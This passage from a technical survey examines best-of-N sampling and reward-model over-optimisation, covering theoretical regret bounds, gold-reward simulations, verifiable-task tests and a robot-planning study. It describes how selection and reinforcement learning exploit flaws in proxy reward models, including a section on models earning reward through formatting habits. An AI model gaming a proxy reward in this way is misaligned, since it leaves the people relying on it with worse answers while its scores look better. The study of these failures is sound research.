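At the best compromise, the guaranteed regret shrinks in proportion to $\varepsilon^{2/3}$, whereas the unavoidable loss shrinks in proportion to $\varepsilon$. Making $\varepsilon$ eight times smaller cuts the unavoidable loss to an eighth but best-of-N's guaranteed regret only to about a quarter. Huang and colleagues prove that this gap is real by constructing, for every N, a problem with a modest C on which best-of-N has regret of order $\varepsilon^{2/3}$ or worse.

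The constructed problem can differ for each N, so the theorem shows that nobody can pick a reliably good N from C and $\varepsilon$ alone. It doesn't rule out finding a good N for a particular task by testing several values on examples with known true rewards, as a careful developer would.

Best-of-N also has a much better guarantee when the target doesn't make any single answer far likelier than the base model does. C is only an average and can hide extreme cases. Suppose a target behaves like the base model 99% of the time, and the other 1% of the time gives answers that the base model writes once in 10,000 tries. C is about 2, yet the target makes those rare answers 100 times likelier. If a target makes no answer more than $C_\infty$ times likelier, the regret of best-of-N is at most about

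$$e^{-N/C_\infty} + \sqrt{N\varepsilon^2}$$

On tasks where answers are either right or wrong, C and $C_\infty$ are equal for a target that picks at random among the right answers. With both equal to 2 and $\varepsilon$ = 0.01, the guarantee is about 0.04 at N = 10, whereas the general formula gives 0.23 at N = 240. The case against best-of-N is therefore weakest for tasks like GSM8K and strongest for tasks where quality varies by degree and the best answers are rare.

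### InferenceTimePessimism, step by step

In Huang and colleagues' own algorithm, InferenceTimePessimism, N controls the amount of searching and a separate parameter, $\beta$, controls the amount of caution.

1. Draw N answers and score them.
2. Find the cutoff $\lambda$ that scores exceed by $\beta$ on average, counting any score below the cutoff as an excess of zero.
3. Go through a batch of N answers in the order the model drew them. Accept each with probability $(\text{score} - \lambda)/(1 - \lambda)$, and never accept one that scores below the cutoff.
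4. Return the first accepted answer. If the batch runs out, return one more random draw.

The theory uses a fresh batch in step 3. In the experiments, the researchers reused the first batch and returned the highest-scoring sample if they accepted none.

The example that opened the previous section shows what $\beta$ does. Let its low-scoring wrong answers (80%), right answers (19.9%) and overrated answers (0.1%) score 0, 0.8 and 1. When N is large, the algorithm gives these results:

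| $\beta$ | Cutoff | Returned answer is right | Average draws before one is accepted |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | −0.34 | 45% | 3 |
| 0.1 | 0.30 | 99% | 7 |
| 0.01 | 0.75 | 98% | 25 |
| 0.001 | 0.80 | 80% | 204 |
| 0.0001 | 0.90 | 0% | 1,000 |

Best-of-1,000 was right only 37% of the time. With $\beta$ = 0.1, the new algorithm is still right 99% of the time even with a million samples, because acceptance is partly random and the overrated answers are too rare to be selected often. But if $\beta$ is too small, only the overrated answers pass the cutoff, and the result is as bad as best-of-N at its worst.

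The guarantee has three terms. Again leaving out constants, the regret is at most

$$\sqrt{C\varepsilon^2} + \beta C + \frac{\varepsilon^2}{\beta}$$

The first is the loss that no rule can avoid, the second is the loss from being cautious, and the third is the loss that scoring errors can still cause. Setting $\beta = \varepsilon/\sqrt{C}$ makes all three equal, so the total is within a constant factor of the best possible. With C = 2 and $\varepsilon$ = 0.01, the total is 0.04, compared with 0.23 for best-of-N under the same general conditions. In the worked example, the recommended $\beta$ is 0.042, which gives a right answer 99% of the time.

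This bound doesn't depend on N once the algorithm has enough samples to estimate the cutoff and accept an answer, which takes roughly $1/\beta$ times a logarithmic factor. In best-of-N, the maximum factor by which selection can raise an answer's probability grows with N. Here the maximum is fixed at $(1-\lambda)/\beta$, so extra samples only bring the output closer to a fixed distribution. True reward can still fall as N grows if it starts above the bound, but it can't fall below it.

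The fixed distribution maximises average score minus $\beta$ times a penalty for moving away from the base model. The penalty is the *chi-squared divergence*, which equals (C − 1)/2 when C compares the new distribution with the base model. It averages the probability ratio, whereas KL divergence averages the ratio's logarithm, so it is much more sensitive to rare answers. The previous section's model gives one-in-a-trillion answers one time in a thousand. Its KL divergence is only about 0.02 nats, but C is about a million.

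A chi-squared penalty can also require fewer samples than a KL penalty. Huang and colleagues show that the number of samples the same accept-or-reject method needs grows roughly in proportion to $1/\beta$ with the chi-squared penalty, but can grow exponentially in $1/\beta$ with the KL penalty.

### The comparison on GSM8K

Huang and colleagues tested both selection rules on the GSM8K maths problems. For each question they drew about 20,000 answers at temperature 1, then repeatedly picked sets of 8,192 from that pool and ran both rules on each set. The table shows the change in accuracy relative to the base model, for two base models and four reward models, with the reward models ordered from smallest to largest.

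| Reward model | Phi-3-Mini, best-of-N | Phi-3-Mini, InferenceTimePessimism | Mistral-7B, best-of-N | Mistral-7B, InferenceTimePessimism |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OASST | −5.6% | +0.9% | −12.1% | +4.2% |
| GEMMA-RM | +4.1% | +5.6% | +22.5% | +25.4% |
| LLAMA-RM | +12.1% | +12.0% | +58.3% | +57.3% |
| ARMO-RM | +13.1% | +12.4% | +63.7% | +53.2% |

The standard errors are about 1 point for Phi-3-Mini and 2 for Mistral-7B. With OASST, the smallest reward model, best-of-N did worse than no selection. Accuracy first rose with N, then fell while the proxy reward kept climbing. InferenceTimePessimism prevented this loss, but for Phi-3-Mini it gained almost nothing over a single random answer, as one would expect if the reward model's scores contain little useful information.

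With ARMO-RM and Mistral-7B, best-of-N won by about ten points. Huang and colleagues examined one question in detail, using answers from a third model, and found that ARMO-RM's highest score for a wrong answer was below its highest score for a right one. When a reward model scores answers this way, it is best to choose the highest-scoring answer from a large sample, and a more cautious rule loses some accuracy.

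The comparison also favours the new algorithm, because the researchers gave it the best value of $\beta$ they found but fixed N at 8,192 for best-of-N, well past its peak with the weak scorer. They report that best-of-N performs about as well when N is well chosen, and they attribute this to the tasks having right-or-wrong answers, a case where their theory predicts this result. They also tried AlpacaEval 2.0, a benchmark of open-ended requests judged by a language model, but the results were too noisy to separate the two methods. The experiments therefore support the claim that the algorithm is safer at large N, but they don't show that its best result beats the best result of best-of-N.

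### Counting wins instead of points

Sriraman and Block argue that Huang and colleagues chose the wrong measures. Mean squared error depends on the scale of the scores, but that scale doesn't affect which response best-of-N picks. And because developers train most reward models on comparisons, nobody observes a numerical true reward for something like a summary.

They measure success by *win rate*, the chance that the returned answer is better than a fresh random draw from the base model, counting a tie as half a win. They measure the scorer's error on pairs as well. Their $\varepsilon_{pw}$ is how often the scorer and the true reward disagree about which of two random answers is better, with half a disagreement if only one of them sees a tie. Leaving out constants and logarithmic factors, they prove that best-of-N's regret in win rate is at most

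$$N \varepsilon_{pw} + \sum_y \max\bigl(0,\; q(y) - N p(y)\bigr)$$

The sum is the total amount by which the target's probabilities exceed N times the base model's. If the target picks at random among right answers and the base model is right one time in five, the sum is zero when N is 5 or more.

They then prove that no selection rule can guarantee better than the smallest value of this expression over all N, apart from constant and logarithmic factors. Best-of-N reaches that value when N is well chosen, and they show that it needs about as few samples as any rule could.

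Groups A and B show why the conclusion changes. Guessing between them lowered average true reward by 0.35. But an answer from either group beats the 98% of answers that are worthless, so the better group wins 99.5% of comparisons with the base model and the worse one wins 98.5%. Guessing therefore lowers the win rate by only half a percentage point. Huang and colleagues' worst cases depend on large differences in quality among rare answers, which hardly affect the win rate.

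Over-optimisation still occurs after the change of measure. In the example with overrated answers, $\varepsilon_{pw}$ is only about 0.001, yet the win rate falls from 89% at N = 24 to 58% at N = 1,000, and eventually to 40%, worse than the 50% for a random draw.

### Choosing at random from the top fraction

Sriraman and Block's remedy is simpler than InferenceTimePessimism. It draws N answers, keeps the top N/M by score (rounded up), and returns one of them at random. With N = 1,000 and M = 10, it picks from the top 100. If N is no larger than M, only the top answer remains, so the method is ordinary best-of-N.

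In the same example, the top tenth of the model's answers contains 99% right answers and 1% overrated ones, so the selected answer is right 99% of the time however many samples the system draws. M still needs tuning, as $\beta$ does, because with M = 1,000 the method would pick from the top 0.1% of answers, all of which are wrong. The formal guarantee is like the one for best-of-N but with M in place of N, plus a 1/N term that vanishes as N grows.

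They also prove that InferenceTimePessimism's ideal distribution can do worse than this on win rate by an arbitrarily large factor, even with the best possible $\beta$. This is because it uses the sizes of the scores, not just their ranking. If the right answers in the example scored 0.1 instead of 0.8, the ranking would be the same, so best-of-N and the top-fraction rule would give the same results. But an overrated answer would now score ten times as high as a right one, and no value of $\beta$ would get InferenceTimePessimism above about 95% right, while picking from the top fifth would give 99.5%.

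Sriraman and Block report no experiments with their rule. They expect best-of-N to remain the usual choice where users don't need protection against a large N.

### What the two papers disagree about

One theorem shows that best-of-N is suboptimal and another shows that it is optimal. Both can be true because they define success and scorer error differently. A scorer that ranks every pair correctly can have a huge squared error, and one with a tiny squared error can misrank many pairs if most answers are nearly tied. When answers are either right or wrong, win rate is a rescaled version of average true reward, and both papers conclude that a well-tuned best-of-N is close to optimal. Liu and colleagues mention further work that uses another definition of success, regret against the best policy under a KL penalty.

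The underlying disagreement is about what users care about. Win rate counts a slightly worse email summary and a dangerously misleading one as the same loss. Average true reward is the better measure when a rare bad answer could do serious harm, or when the purpose of sampling is to find a rare brilliant one, provided someone can put sensible numbers on that reward. For everyday chat replies, where people can say which answer they prefer but not by how much, Sriraman and Block have the stronger case.

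Some benchmarks compare a model's answers with those of a stronger model. Sriraman and Block extend their guarantees to this case, but the bounds grow in proportion to L, the largest ratio, over all answers, of the stronger model's probability of producing an answer to the base model's. If the stronger model often produces answers that the base model almost never does, L is very large and the guarantee is of little use.

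It is also unclear which kind of error is small in real reward models. Sriraman and Block point out that training on comparisons targets pairwise error more directly. But both papers average the error over ordinary answers, which reveals little about the error on the highest-scoring ones. Testing these and other cautious rules in practice matters more here than choosing between definitions.

### The generator stays fixed

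Both papers assume independent draws from a fixed base model. Sriraman and Block leave adaptive sampling, where earlier results influence later draws, to future work. These limits therefore don't cover a method that shows the generator its earlier attempts. If feedback raised the chance of a right answer from 2% to 20%, C would fall from 50 to 5, and the unavoidable loss would shrink by about two-thirds if the scorer's error stayed the same. That error could grow, because $\varepsilon$ measures it on the original model's answers, and the scorer may judge the revised answers less accurately.

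## Simulations with a stand-in for the true reward

In theory, true reward can rise, level off or fall as N grows, depending on the scorer's errors. To find out what happens with real reward models, researchers need the true reward of the winning answers at N = 100, 1,000 or 10,000. For email summaries, only people can supply those judgements. They would have to judge many winning answers for each scorer, because the differences between one N and the next are small and people often disagree.

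The usual way round this is to let a large reward model play the part of the human. Its score, the *gold reward*, counts as the true reward by definition. The experiment then runs like this:

1. The base model writes pairs of answers to a set of prompts, and the gold model marks the better answer in each pair.
2. Researchers train smaller reward models, the proxies, on those choices, as they would on human ones.
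3. The base model writes thousands of answers to new prompts, and both the proxy and the gold model score them all.
4. For each N, the researchers work out the average gold reward of the answers that the proxy would select.

In *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization*, Coste, Anwar and colleagues (2023) generated 12,500 answers to each of 1,000 prompts, or 12.5 million in total, which is too many for a human panel to score. Generating the answers and scoring them with both models took about 700 hours on one data-centre chip.

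### The original experiment

Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) introduced the design at OpenAI in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, using GPT-3-family models, which are weak by today's standards. Their gold model had 6 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers in a network), the proxies had between 3 million and 3 billion, and the base model had 1.2 billion. The gold model labelled 100,000 pairs, and the researchers held back a tenth for testing.

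As N grew, gold reward rose and then fell while proxy reward kept climbing. Let *d* be the square root of the KL divergence from the base model, and set the average gold reward of a random answer to zero. The average gold reward of the selected answer then closely followed

$$R(d) = d(\alpha - \beta d)$$

where $\alpha$ sets how fast quality improves at first and $\beta$ how strongly the decline sets in. Each proxy has its own values of both. The curve peaks at $d = \alpha/2\beta$, where the gold reward is $\alpha^2/4\beta$, and the whole gain has gone by $d = \alpha/\beta$. That is twice the distance and so four times the KL divergence, which takes an enormous number of samples because KL divergence grows only with the logarithm of N. For a proxy whose curve peaks at N = 100, the formula gives:

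| N | KL divergence (nats) | Share of the peak gain |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0% |
| 10 | 1.4 | 86% |
| 100 | 3.6 | 100% |
| 1,000 | 5.9 | 92% |
| 10,000 | 8.2 | 74% |
| 60,000 | 10.0 | 56% |
| 5,000,000 | 14.4 | under 1% |

Drawing ten times too many samples reduces the gain by 8%, and drawing ten times too few reduces it by 14%. This decline is much gentler than in the invented example with overrated answers.

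Gao and colleagues chose the formula after seeing results only up to N = 1,000. It then accurately predicted new best-of-N results up to N = 60,000, which is stronger evidence than a good fit to existing data. The formula could still fail for a scorer with a rare flaw. It must also fail at some large enough N, because it eventually predicts a reward below that of the worst answer the model can write.

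If true reward and the proxy's error were independent and normally distributed, true reward would rise linearly with proxy reward and never fall. Gao and colleagues therefore attribute most of the decline to answers unlike those in the proxy's training data. For example, a proxy might learn that longer answers are better because that was true of every answer it trained on, then keep rewarding length after it stops helping.

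### What moves the peak

Larger proxies did better. As proxy size grew, $\beta$ shrank smoothly, and the peak became higher and came later.

More training data also raised gold reward and reduced over-optimisation, though $\alpha$ and $\beta$ didn't vary with the amount of data in any simple way. With fewer than about 2,000 comparisons, proxies of every size did little better than guessing. Training repeatedly on the same comparisons made little difference. On a measure of prediction error where guessing scores 0.693, one pass over 2,000 comparisons gave 0.686 and four passes gave 0.684, while one pass over 8,000 different comparisons gave 0.655.

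A base model with 6 billion parameters started from better answers than the one with 1.2 billion and gained less from selection. But its gold reward peaked at almost the same KL divergence, and the gap between proxy and gold reward was almost the same. In this experiment, then, the point at which further selection lowered the gold reward depended on the scorer and hardly on the size of the base model.

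### Reinforcement learning at the same KL divergence

Gao and colleagues ran the same test with reinforcement learning, which adjusts a model's weights so that answers with a high proxy reward become more likely. Gold reward followed a similar formula, $d(\alpha - \beta \log d)$, with its own $\alpha$ and $\beta$. At a given KL divergence, reinforcement learning usually gained less than best-of-N and also lost less to over-optimisation.

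This doesn't make reinforcement learning safer. Training can change a model in ways that have no effect on quality, such as ending emails with "Kind regards" instead of "Best wishes", and every such change adds to the KL divergence. Best-of-N adds very little KL divergence in this way. *Theoretical Limits of Language Model Alignment* (2026) derives the highest average reward any method can reach at each KL divergence, and best-of-N stayed close to that limit in its experiments. Gao and colleagues concluded that KL divergence is a poor way to compare methods. When they compared best-of-N and reinforcement learning at equal proxy reward, the curves looked much more alike, and reinforcement learning reached a higher peak.

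Reinforcement learning can also exploit a proxy in ways that best-of-N can't. Wang, Du and colleagues (2026), in *Rent-Seeking Language Models*, measured which habits earned proxy reward without earning gold reward. In one pairing of model and proxy, formatting such as bulleted lists accounted for 35% of the gap that had opened between the two rewards by the end of reinforcement learning. Formatting accounted for none of the gap under best-of-N, because selection can only use formatting the base model already produces.

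### Repeating the experiment with other models

Coste and colleagues repeated the experiment with openly available models to prepare for testing ensembles of reward models. They used a 7-billion-parameter gold model and proxies with 7 million to 1.3 billion parameters. The general pattern was the same, but over-optimisation was hard to see, even at N = 12,500, until they flipped 25% of the gold model's labels to imitate human disagreement. Experiments with perfectly consistent labels may therefore make best-of-N look safer than it is with human data.

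Coste and colleagues also trained five proxies that differed only in their random starting point and the order of the data. Some led to over-optimisation and others didn't, including the one with the highest prediction error on held-out comparisons. This suggests that a developer can't rely on prediction error to choose a robust proxy, although Gao and colleagues had found weak evidence that proxies with equal prediction error are equally robust.

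Jinnai, Morimura and colleagues (2024) tested much weaker proxies in *Regularized Best-of-N Sampling with Minimum Bayes Risk Objective for Language Model Alignment*. They trained proxies with 1 billion parameters on 1,000, 2,000 and 4,000 comparisons. Their gold model had 2.8 billion parameters and was trained on all 9,600 comparisons in the same dataset. The table shows how well each proxy's ranking of answers matched the gold model's, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is none.

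| Training comparisons | Rank correlation with the gold model |
|---|---|
| 1,000 | 0.19 |
| 2,000 | 0.33 |
| 4,000 | 0.36 |

Gold reward again rose and then fell, and with limited training data it declined beyond N = 32. Even a scorer that agrees only weakly with the gold model can be worth using for a small number of samples. The correlations also varied widely, with standard deviations above 0.2, so even with an average of 0.36, the proxy's ranking may be nearly useless on some prompts.

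### Results with current reward models

Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026) ran the largest recent simulation of this kind in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*. Their gold model has 70 billion parameters, and their proxies, built on Qwen3 models, have 0.6 to 4 billion. They varied the training data from 600 to 300,000 comparisons and drew 8,192 answers to each of 128 test prompts.

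They wanted to find out how the height of the peak depends on the amount of data, which Gao and colleagues couldn't determine. The peak gain in gold reward grew roughly in line with $\sqrt{\log M}$, where *M* is the number of comparisons. On that curve, going from 600 to about 10,000 comparisons gives half the improvement of going from 600 to 300,000. For the smallest proxy, $\log M$ fits about equally well (it explains 99.0% of the variation, compared with 99.2% for $\sqrt{\log M}$), so the exact formula is less certain than the diminishing returns. The pattern also held when the researchers added random noise that changed about a third of the labels.

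A simple argument explains why returns diminish. *M* comparisons involve at most 2*M* different answers and, in Aouad and colleagues' idealised model, reveal nothing about any others. The most anyone can do with the data is to find the best of those answers that suit the prompt. If quality follows a bell curve with standard deviation $\sigma$, the average gain is at most

$$\sigma\sqrt{2\min\{K,\ \log(1 + 2pM)\}}$$

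where *K* is the KL divergence from the base model and *p* is the chance that any given answer suits the prompt. Once *K* exceeds the logarithm, more selection can't raise this limit without more data. Real reward models do generalise to answers they have never seen, which the argument represents only crudely, through *p*. It also limits the gain without predicting how far quality falls after the peak.

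*Mitigating Reward Hacking in RLHF via Bayesian Non-negative Reward Modeling* (2026) ran best-of-N up to N = 405 with three proxies and a gold model built on Mistral-7B. Proxy reward rose for all three. The conventional reward model's selections had the highest proxy scores but the lowest gold scores.

Wang and colleagues found that gold reward levelled off instead of falling, though they used reinforcement learning. Between 41% and 66% of the final gain in proxy reward had no matching gain in gold reward, yet gold reward never dropped more than 0.10 standard deviations below its peak. They attribute the plateau to the penalty on KL divergence they used in training. Gao and colleagues had found that such a penalty acts like early stopping and doesn't improve the gold reward available at a given KL divergence. Both results make sense if the penalty keeps the model from moving much past the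 point where gold reward peaks.

### Can a gold model stand in for people?

The gold model is also a learned scorer and makes errors. Gao and colleagues list the winning answers to the riddle "What is full of holes but still holds water?" At N = 10, the proxy selected "A sponge", which had a gold reward of 0.48. From N = 100 to N = 1,000, it selected a sentence about tornadoes, with a gold reward of −0.34. At N = 30,000, it selected a sentence about potholes damaging passing vehicles, with a gold reward of 0.55. Most people would say that only the first answer was right, but the gold reward at N = 30,000 was higher than at N = 10.

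Errors that the proxy and gold models share are harder to notice. If both score long summaries too highly, extra length counts as real improvement, and the experiment shows no over-optimisation even when a reader would see a lot of it. In the conference version of their paper, Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2023) added that the design therefore gives only a lower bound on over-optimisation, and that the underestimate probably grows as the proxy approaches the gold model's size.

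The experiment can also overestimate over-optimisation, so its result is not strictly a lower bound. Selecting with a proxy that lacks some quirk of the gold model lowers the gold reward, even if no reader would care about that quirk. Underestimates still seem more likely, because the proxy is trained on the gold model's labels and so tends to learn its quirks.

Jinnai and colleagues' results show that the choice of gold model can change an experiment's conclusion. SHP-Large and SHP-XL are reward models trained by the same procedure, and their rankings have a correlation of 0.66. SHP-Large's correlation with two less closely related models is only 0.29 and 0.20. When SHP-XL graded the answers selected using SHP-Large, a more cautious selection rule had little or no advantage over best-of-N. The cautious rule did better than best-of-N when the less related models graded the answers. An experimenter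 who used only SHP-XL could have concluded that SHP-Large was safe to optimise.

Using models from different families reduces this risk. Wang and colleagues averaged the scores of two gold models, one built on Qwen and one on Llama, and checked them against judges from other families. The judges agreed with the gold reward on 85% to 87% of pairs, while the two gold models agreed with each other on 91%. Part of that difference may come from noise in the judges. But both gold models belong to the same Skywork series, so their agreement isn't fully independent evidence that they are right.

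In the same experiment, proxies overrated answers from their own family by 0.10 to 0.17 standard deviations compared with proxies from other families. This family bias was already present in single random answers and barely changed as N grew to 256, so it raised scores without making over-optimisation steeper.

Some recent work still takes all its models from one family. *Scaling Laws for Generative Reward Models* (2026), which didn't test best-of-N, used a Qwen3 gold model to train Qwen3 proxies and then checked the results with another Qwen3 judge. The paper calls that check inconclusive and notes that it involved neither human evaluation nor a second model family.

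## Tests on tasks whose answers can be checked

When a task has a checkable answer, an experiment doesn't need a gold model. A reward model picks a candidate, and the researchers then compare it with an answer key, run it against a test suite, or carry it out in a simulator. The check plays no part in the selection and doesn't share the reward model's biases. Checking every candidate also measures coverage, the share of problems for which at least one candidate is correct.

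The checks make mistakes too. In *Large Language Monkeys*, Brown, Juravsky and colleagues (2024) found that 11.3% of the real software problems in SWE-bench Lite had tests that could pass and fail the same program on different runs. For 35 of 122 competition programming problems in CodeContests, the tests rejected solutions that the data set itself lists as correct. When answers are checked against a key, a model can reach the right number by bad reasoning. This seems to be uncommon on the maths problems in GSM8K, where Brown and colleagues read 105 solutions marked right and found valid reasoning in 96.

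### Early tests on maths problems

Cobbe, Kosaraju and colleagues (2021), in *Training Verifiers to Solve Math Word Problems*, introduced GSM8K and reported over-optimisation on it. They used a 6-billion-parameter model to generate 100 solutions to each training problem, and labelled each solution right or wrong using the answer key. They then trained a verifier of the same size on these labels to estimate the probability that a solution is right. On new problems, accuracy rose as the verifier chose among more solutions, up to 400, and then began to fall. They attributed the fall to wrong solutions that the verifier rated highly. In most of their tests they used 100 solutions, which gave most of the gain with a quarter as many solutions.

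They also found that as they trained the generator for longer, its accuracy with one guess kept rising, but the share of problems it solved at least once in 100 guesses fell, because it grew overconfident and its guesses became less varied. This made it worse at supplying candidates, so they stopped after two passes over the training data.

Some later verifiers reached their limit with far fewer candidates. In *V-STaR* (2024), a conventional verifier, trained to predict whether a solution is right, couldn't search effectively among more than 4 candidates on GSM8K. A verifier trained on the same data by comparing right solutions with wrong ones did much better, though beyond 64 candidates its lead over majority voting began to shrink slightly.

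Brown and colleagues drew 10,000 solutions from Llama 3 8B Instruct for each of 128 problems from MATH, a set of competition problems. They tried three ways of choosing an answer: a majority vote, the highest score from the reward model ArmoRM, and a vote weighted by ArmoRM's scores.

| Problems solved | 100 samples | 10,000 samples |
|---|---|---|
| At least one sample is right | 82.9% | 98.4% |
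| Best of the three ways of choosing | 40.5% | 41.4% |

Right answers kept appearing as more samples were drawn, but the selection methods had stopped improving by about 100 samples. With 10,000 samples, even the best method failed to pick a right answer that was in the pool for more than half of the problems. A majority vote is bound to stop improving, because a rare right answer doesn't change which answer is most common. A reward model could in principle pick out the rare right answer, but ArmoRM mostly didn't.

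The same study also found a plateau with the opposite cause. None of the eight Pythia models, a family of small open models, solved any CodeContests problem in 10,000 attempts, so a scorer had no correct answers to pick. Extra tools don't always raise coverage, the share of questions with at least one correct answer among the samples. In *Selecting or Solving?* (2026), a model could zoom in, crop images and fetch more frames while it answered 500 questions about videos, but its coverage was exactly the same as without these tools.

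### Programs that pass weak tests

Stroebl, Kapoor and Narayanan (2024), in *The Limits of Inference Scaling Through Resampling*, studied a system that keeps writing programs until one passes a set of tests. The system used the tests from HumanEval, a set of short Python tasks with a few tests each. The researchers then checked whether the returned program was correct using HumanEval+, which adds many more tests to the same tasks. One program that passed only the original tests was supposed to return the positive numbers in a list, but it also turned decimals into whole numbers. The original tests missed this error because they contained only whole numbers.

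Accuracy in such a system levels off at the share of passing programs that are correct, as the earlier analysis of pass-or-fail checkers predicts. Stroebl and colleagues found that this share was lower for weaker models. Several could never match a single attempt by GPT-4o, however many attempts they made.

Counted this way, accuracy reaches a plateau and doesn't fall. Stroebl and colleagues get a decline by charging for wrong programs. Suppose a right program is worth 1, a wrong one costs *c*, and returning nothing is worth 0. If a fraction *p* of the passing programs for some task are right, returning one is worth

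$$p - c(1 - p)$$

on average. With *c* = 4, this is positive only if more than 80% of passing programs are right. For any one task the sign never changes, so further attempts either always help or always hurt. The average over many tasks can still rise and then fall. The model solves the easy tasks in its first few attempts, and the passing programs that turn up later are mostly for hard tasks, where more of them are wrong. At *c* = 4, the best number of attempts was 5 or fewer for all four Llama models in the comparison. When the cost was high enough, it was best not to try at all.

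How much harm a wrong program does depends on its use. A programmer who reviews every suggestion loses a few minutes, while a bug in security software can cost far more than the program was worth. Stroebl and colleagues don't estimate *c* for any real deployment.

### Thirteen reward models on five tasks

In October 2026, Gui and colleagues followed their simulations with a much broader test on real reward models. They used PPE, a public collection with about 500 prompts per task and 32 answers to each prompt. The answers came from four models released in 2024: Llama 3 8B, Claude 3 Haiku, Gemma 2 9B and GPT-4o mini. The five tasks were MATH, GPQA, MMLU-Pro (multiple-choice questions from many subjects), MBPP+ (short Python programs) and IFEval (instructions that a program can check, such as a word limit). Thirteen reward models scored the answers, giving 65 combinations of reward model and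 task.

For each combination, they took the four highest-scoring answers to every prompt and compared their accuracy with the average of all 32. A negative difference means the top four were less accurate than a random draw. This happened in 6 of the 65 combinations, all on MBPP+.

| Reward model on MBPP+ | Ranks a right program above a wrong one | Top four compared with average | Best N | Accuracy lost by N = 32 |
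|---|---|---|---|---|
| Eurus-7B | 53.7% | −1.4 points | 2 | 5.9 points |
| Skywork-Llama-8B | 51.4% | −2.8 points | 2 | 4.3 points |
| Nemotron-340B | 47.7% | −6.8 points | 1 | 7.6 points |
| InternLM2-1.8B | 46.4% | −3.9 points | 1 | 4.5 points |
| InternLM2-7B | 45.2% | −11.4 points | 1 | 17.1 points |
| Starling-7B | 38.7% | −15.7 points | 1 | 16.5 points |

Only Eurus showed a statistically clear rise followed by a fall. Starling, InternLM2-7B and Nemotron made results worse from the first extra draw. The evidence for the other two is weaker, because their losses could be due to chance given the number of combinations tested. Being larger did not prevent harm, since Nemotron is by far the largest of the thirteen models.

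These scorers can barely tell right programs from wrong ones, and four do worse than chance, whereas the scorer in the opening example of the mathematical analysis was excellent apart from one rare flaw. *Tail Competition Explains Scaling in Best-of-N Sampling for Verifiable Problems* shows that a second draw helps only if the scorer ranks a right answer above a wrong one more than 50% of the time, because with two draws the scorer affects the outcome only when one answer is right and the other wrong. The four reward models below 50% all did best at N = 1, and the two just above it did best at N = 2.

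The result also depended on which base model wrote the programs. The four programs Eurus scored highest were 13 points better than average when Llama 3 8B wrote them, but 12.7 points worse when Claude 3 Haiku did. The other five scorers also helped with some base models and hurt with others. A developer who tests a reward model on one base model's answers therefore can't assume the result holds for another's.

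The highest-scoring wrong programs were about 13% longer than other wrong programs, more likely to be valid Python, and more likely to include a description of what the function does. This doesn't prove that the scorers were rewarding those features. Gui and colleagues also tested a crude scorer that favours longer answers, and the four answers it scored highest were worse than average on all five tasks. The test can therefore detect failures on tasks other than coding, and the thirteen reward models passed it on those tasks.

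### Hiding the question from the scorer

Gui and colleagues also tried to cause a failure. Qwen2.5-7B wrote 256 answers to each of 500 MATH problems, and the reward model Tulu-3 8B scored them twice, once with the question and once without it. With the question, accuracy peaked at N = 64 and then stayed about level. Without it, accuracy peaked at N = 4 and had fallen by 6.0 points at N = 256. The top-scoring 1% of answers were 5.4 points better than average when scored with the question, but 3.1 points worse than average when scored without it.

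The obvious explanation is that a scorer can't judge an answer without knowing the question. Two further runs count against it:

| What Tulu-3 8B received | Ranks right above wrong | Best N | Accuracy lost by N = 256 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Question and answer | 74.1% | 64 | 0.5 points (unclear) |
| "[Question omitted]" and answer | 69.8% | 96 | 0.8 points (unclear) |
| A different problem's question and answer | 61.3% | 16 | 1.0 points (unclear) |
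| Answer alone | 58.1% | 4 | 6.0 points |

In the second run, the scorer had no more information about the question than in the answer-only run, yet there was no clear decline. The difference lies in the format. Reward models are trained on conversations in which a user asks and an assistant answers, but in the answer-only run the researchers presented the answer as the user's message. This format didn't reliably cause a failure, since three other reward models showed no clear decline on the same answer-only input, and neither did Tulu on GSM8K.

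A small mistake in how a program formats the text can make an otherwise usable reward model harm results beyond four samples, so it makes sense for developers to check the input format before concluding that the reward model is at fault.

### Predicting failures and capping N

To test whether the top-four comparison can predict over-optimisation, Gui and colleagues split each combination's prompts into two halves. If the top four did worse than average on one half, they found the best N for that half and capped N at that value on the other. Otherwise they kept N = 32. They then swapped the halves and repeated the test, giving 130 tests in total. The cap clearly helped in nine of them, eight on MBPP+ and one on GPQA.

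If one test where the cap helped and one where it didn't are picked at random, the top-four comparison rates the first as riskier 98.3% of the time. Plain ranking accuracy, which uses the whole range of scores, does so 97.2% of the time. The difference could easily be chance, and neither figure is very precise because the cap helped in only nine tests. The real scorers that failed at the top of the score range were also poor overall, unlike those in the simulations.

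The top-four comparison does have the advantage of pointing to the values of N at risk, in this case those around N = 8.

A third predictor, based only on how widely the top scores are spread, did no better than guessing. It would have been the most convenient because it needs no checked answers, but the shape of the scores doesn't indicate whether the highest ones belong to right answers. The result for Starling-7B is consistent with this. Kwa and colleagues had found no sign of heavy tails in its scores, but using it to choose the best of 32 programs still lowered accuracy by 16.5 points.

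Compared with always using N = 32, the cap raised accuracy by an average of 0.85 points over the 65 combinations and 9.2 points over the six in the table, so those six account for almost all of the gain. Soft best-of-N did about as well on the same data. The cap changes nothing for most scorers, but for a few it prevents a large loss and saves up to 31 samples per prompt. The cap requires a set of checked answers from the same task and generator.

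### A robot that plans with a faulty simulator

In November 2026, Khattar, Liu and colleagues tested selection on a simulated robot arm, where a wrong choice can make the arm hit an obstacle or a person's hand. This is the study of robot-control models mentioned at the start. The robot's control model proposes N short sequences of movements. A physics simulator predicts the result of each over the next five steps, and a score weights safety and progress equally. The robot carries out the best-scoring sequence, then plans again.

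The researchers ran 60 task cases ten times each, with N from 1 to 75. They put errors only into the simulator used for scoring. In one version, its object positions were off by about 10 cm in each direction, and in the other two, its simulated arm responded too weakly or too strongly. They then used an accurate simulator to determine the actual outcome.

| | N = 1 | N = 75, faulty scoring | N = 75, accurate scoring |
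|---|---|---|---|
| Task completed safely | 43.8% | 47.0% | 49.8% |
| Broke a safety rule | 10.3% | 9.1% | 4.5% |

Best-of-N still helped a little overall when the scoring was faulty, but the errors removed about half of the possible gain in safe completion and most of the gain in safety. Even with accurate scoring, safe completion levelled off at about 50% from N = 5 onwards. That plateau must come from the movements that the control model proposes or from a score that looks only five steps ahead, not from errors in the scorer's simulator.

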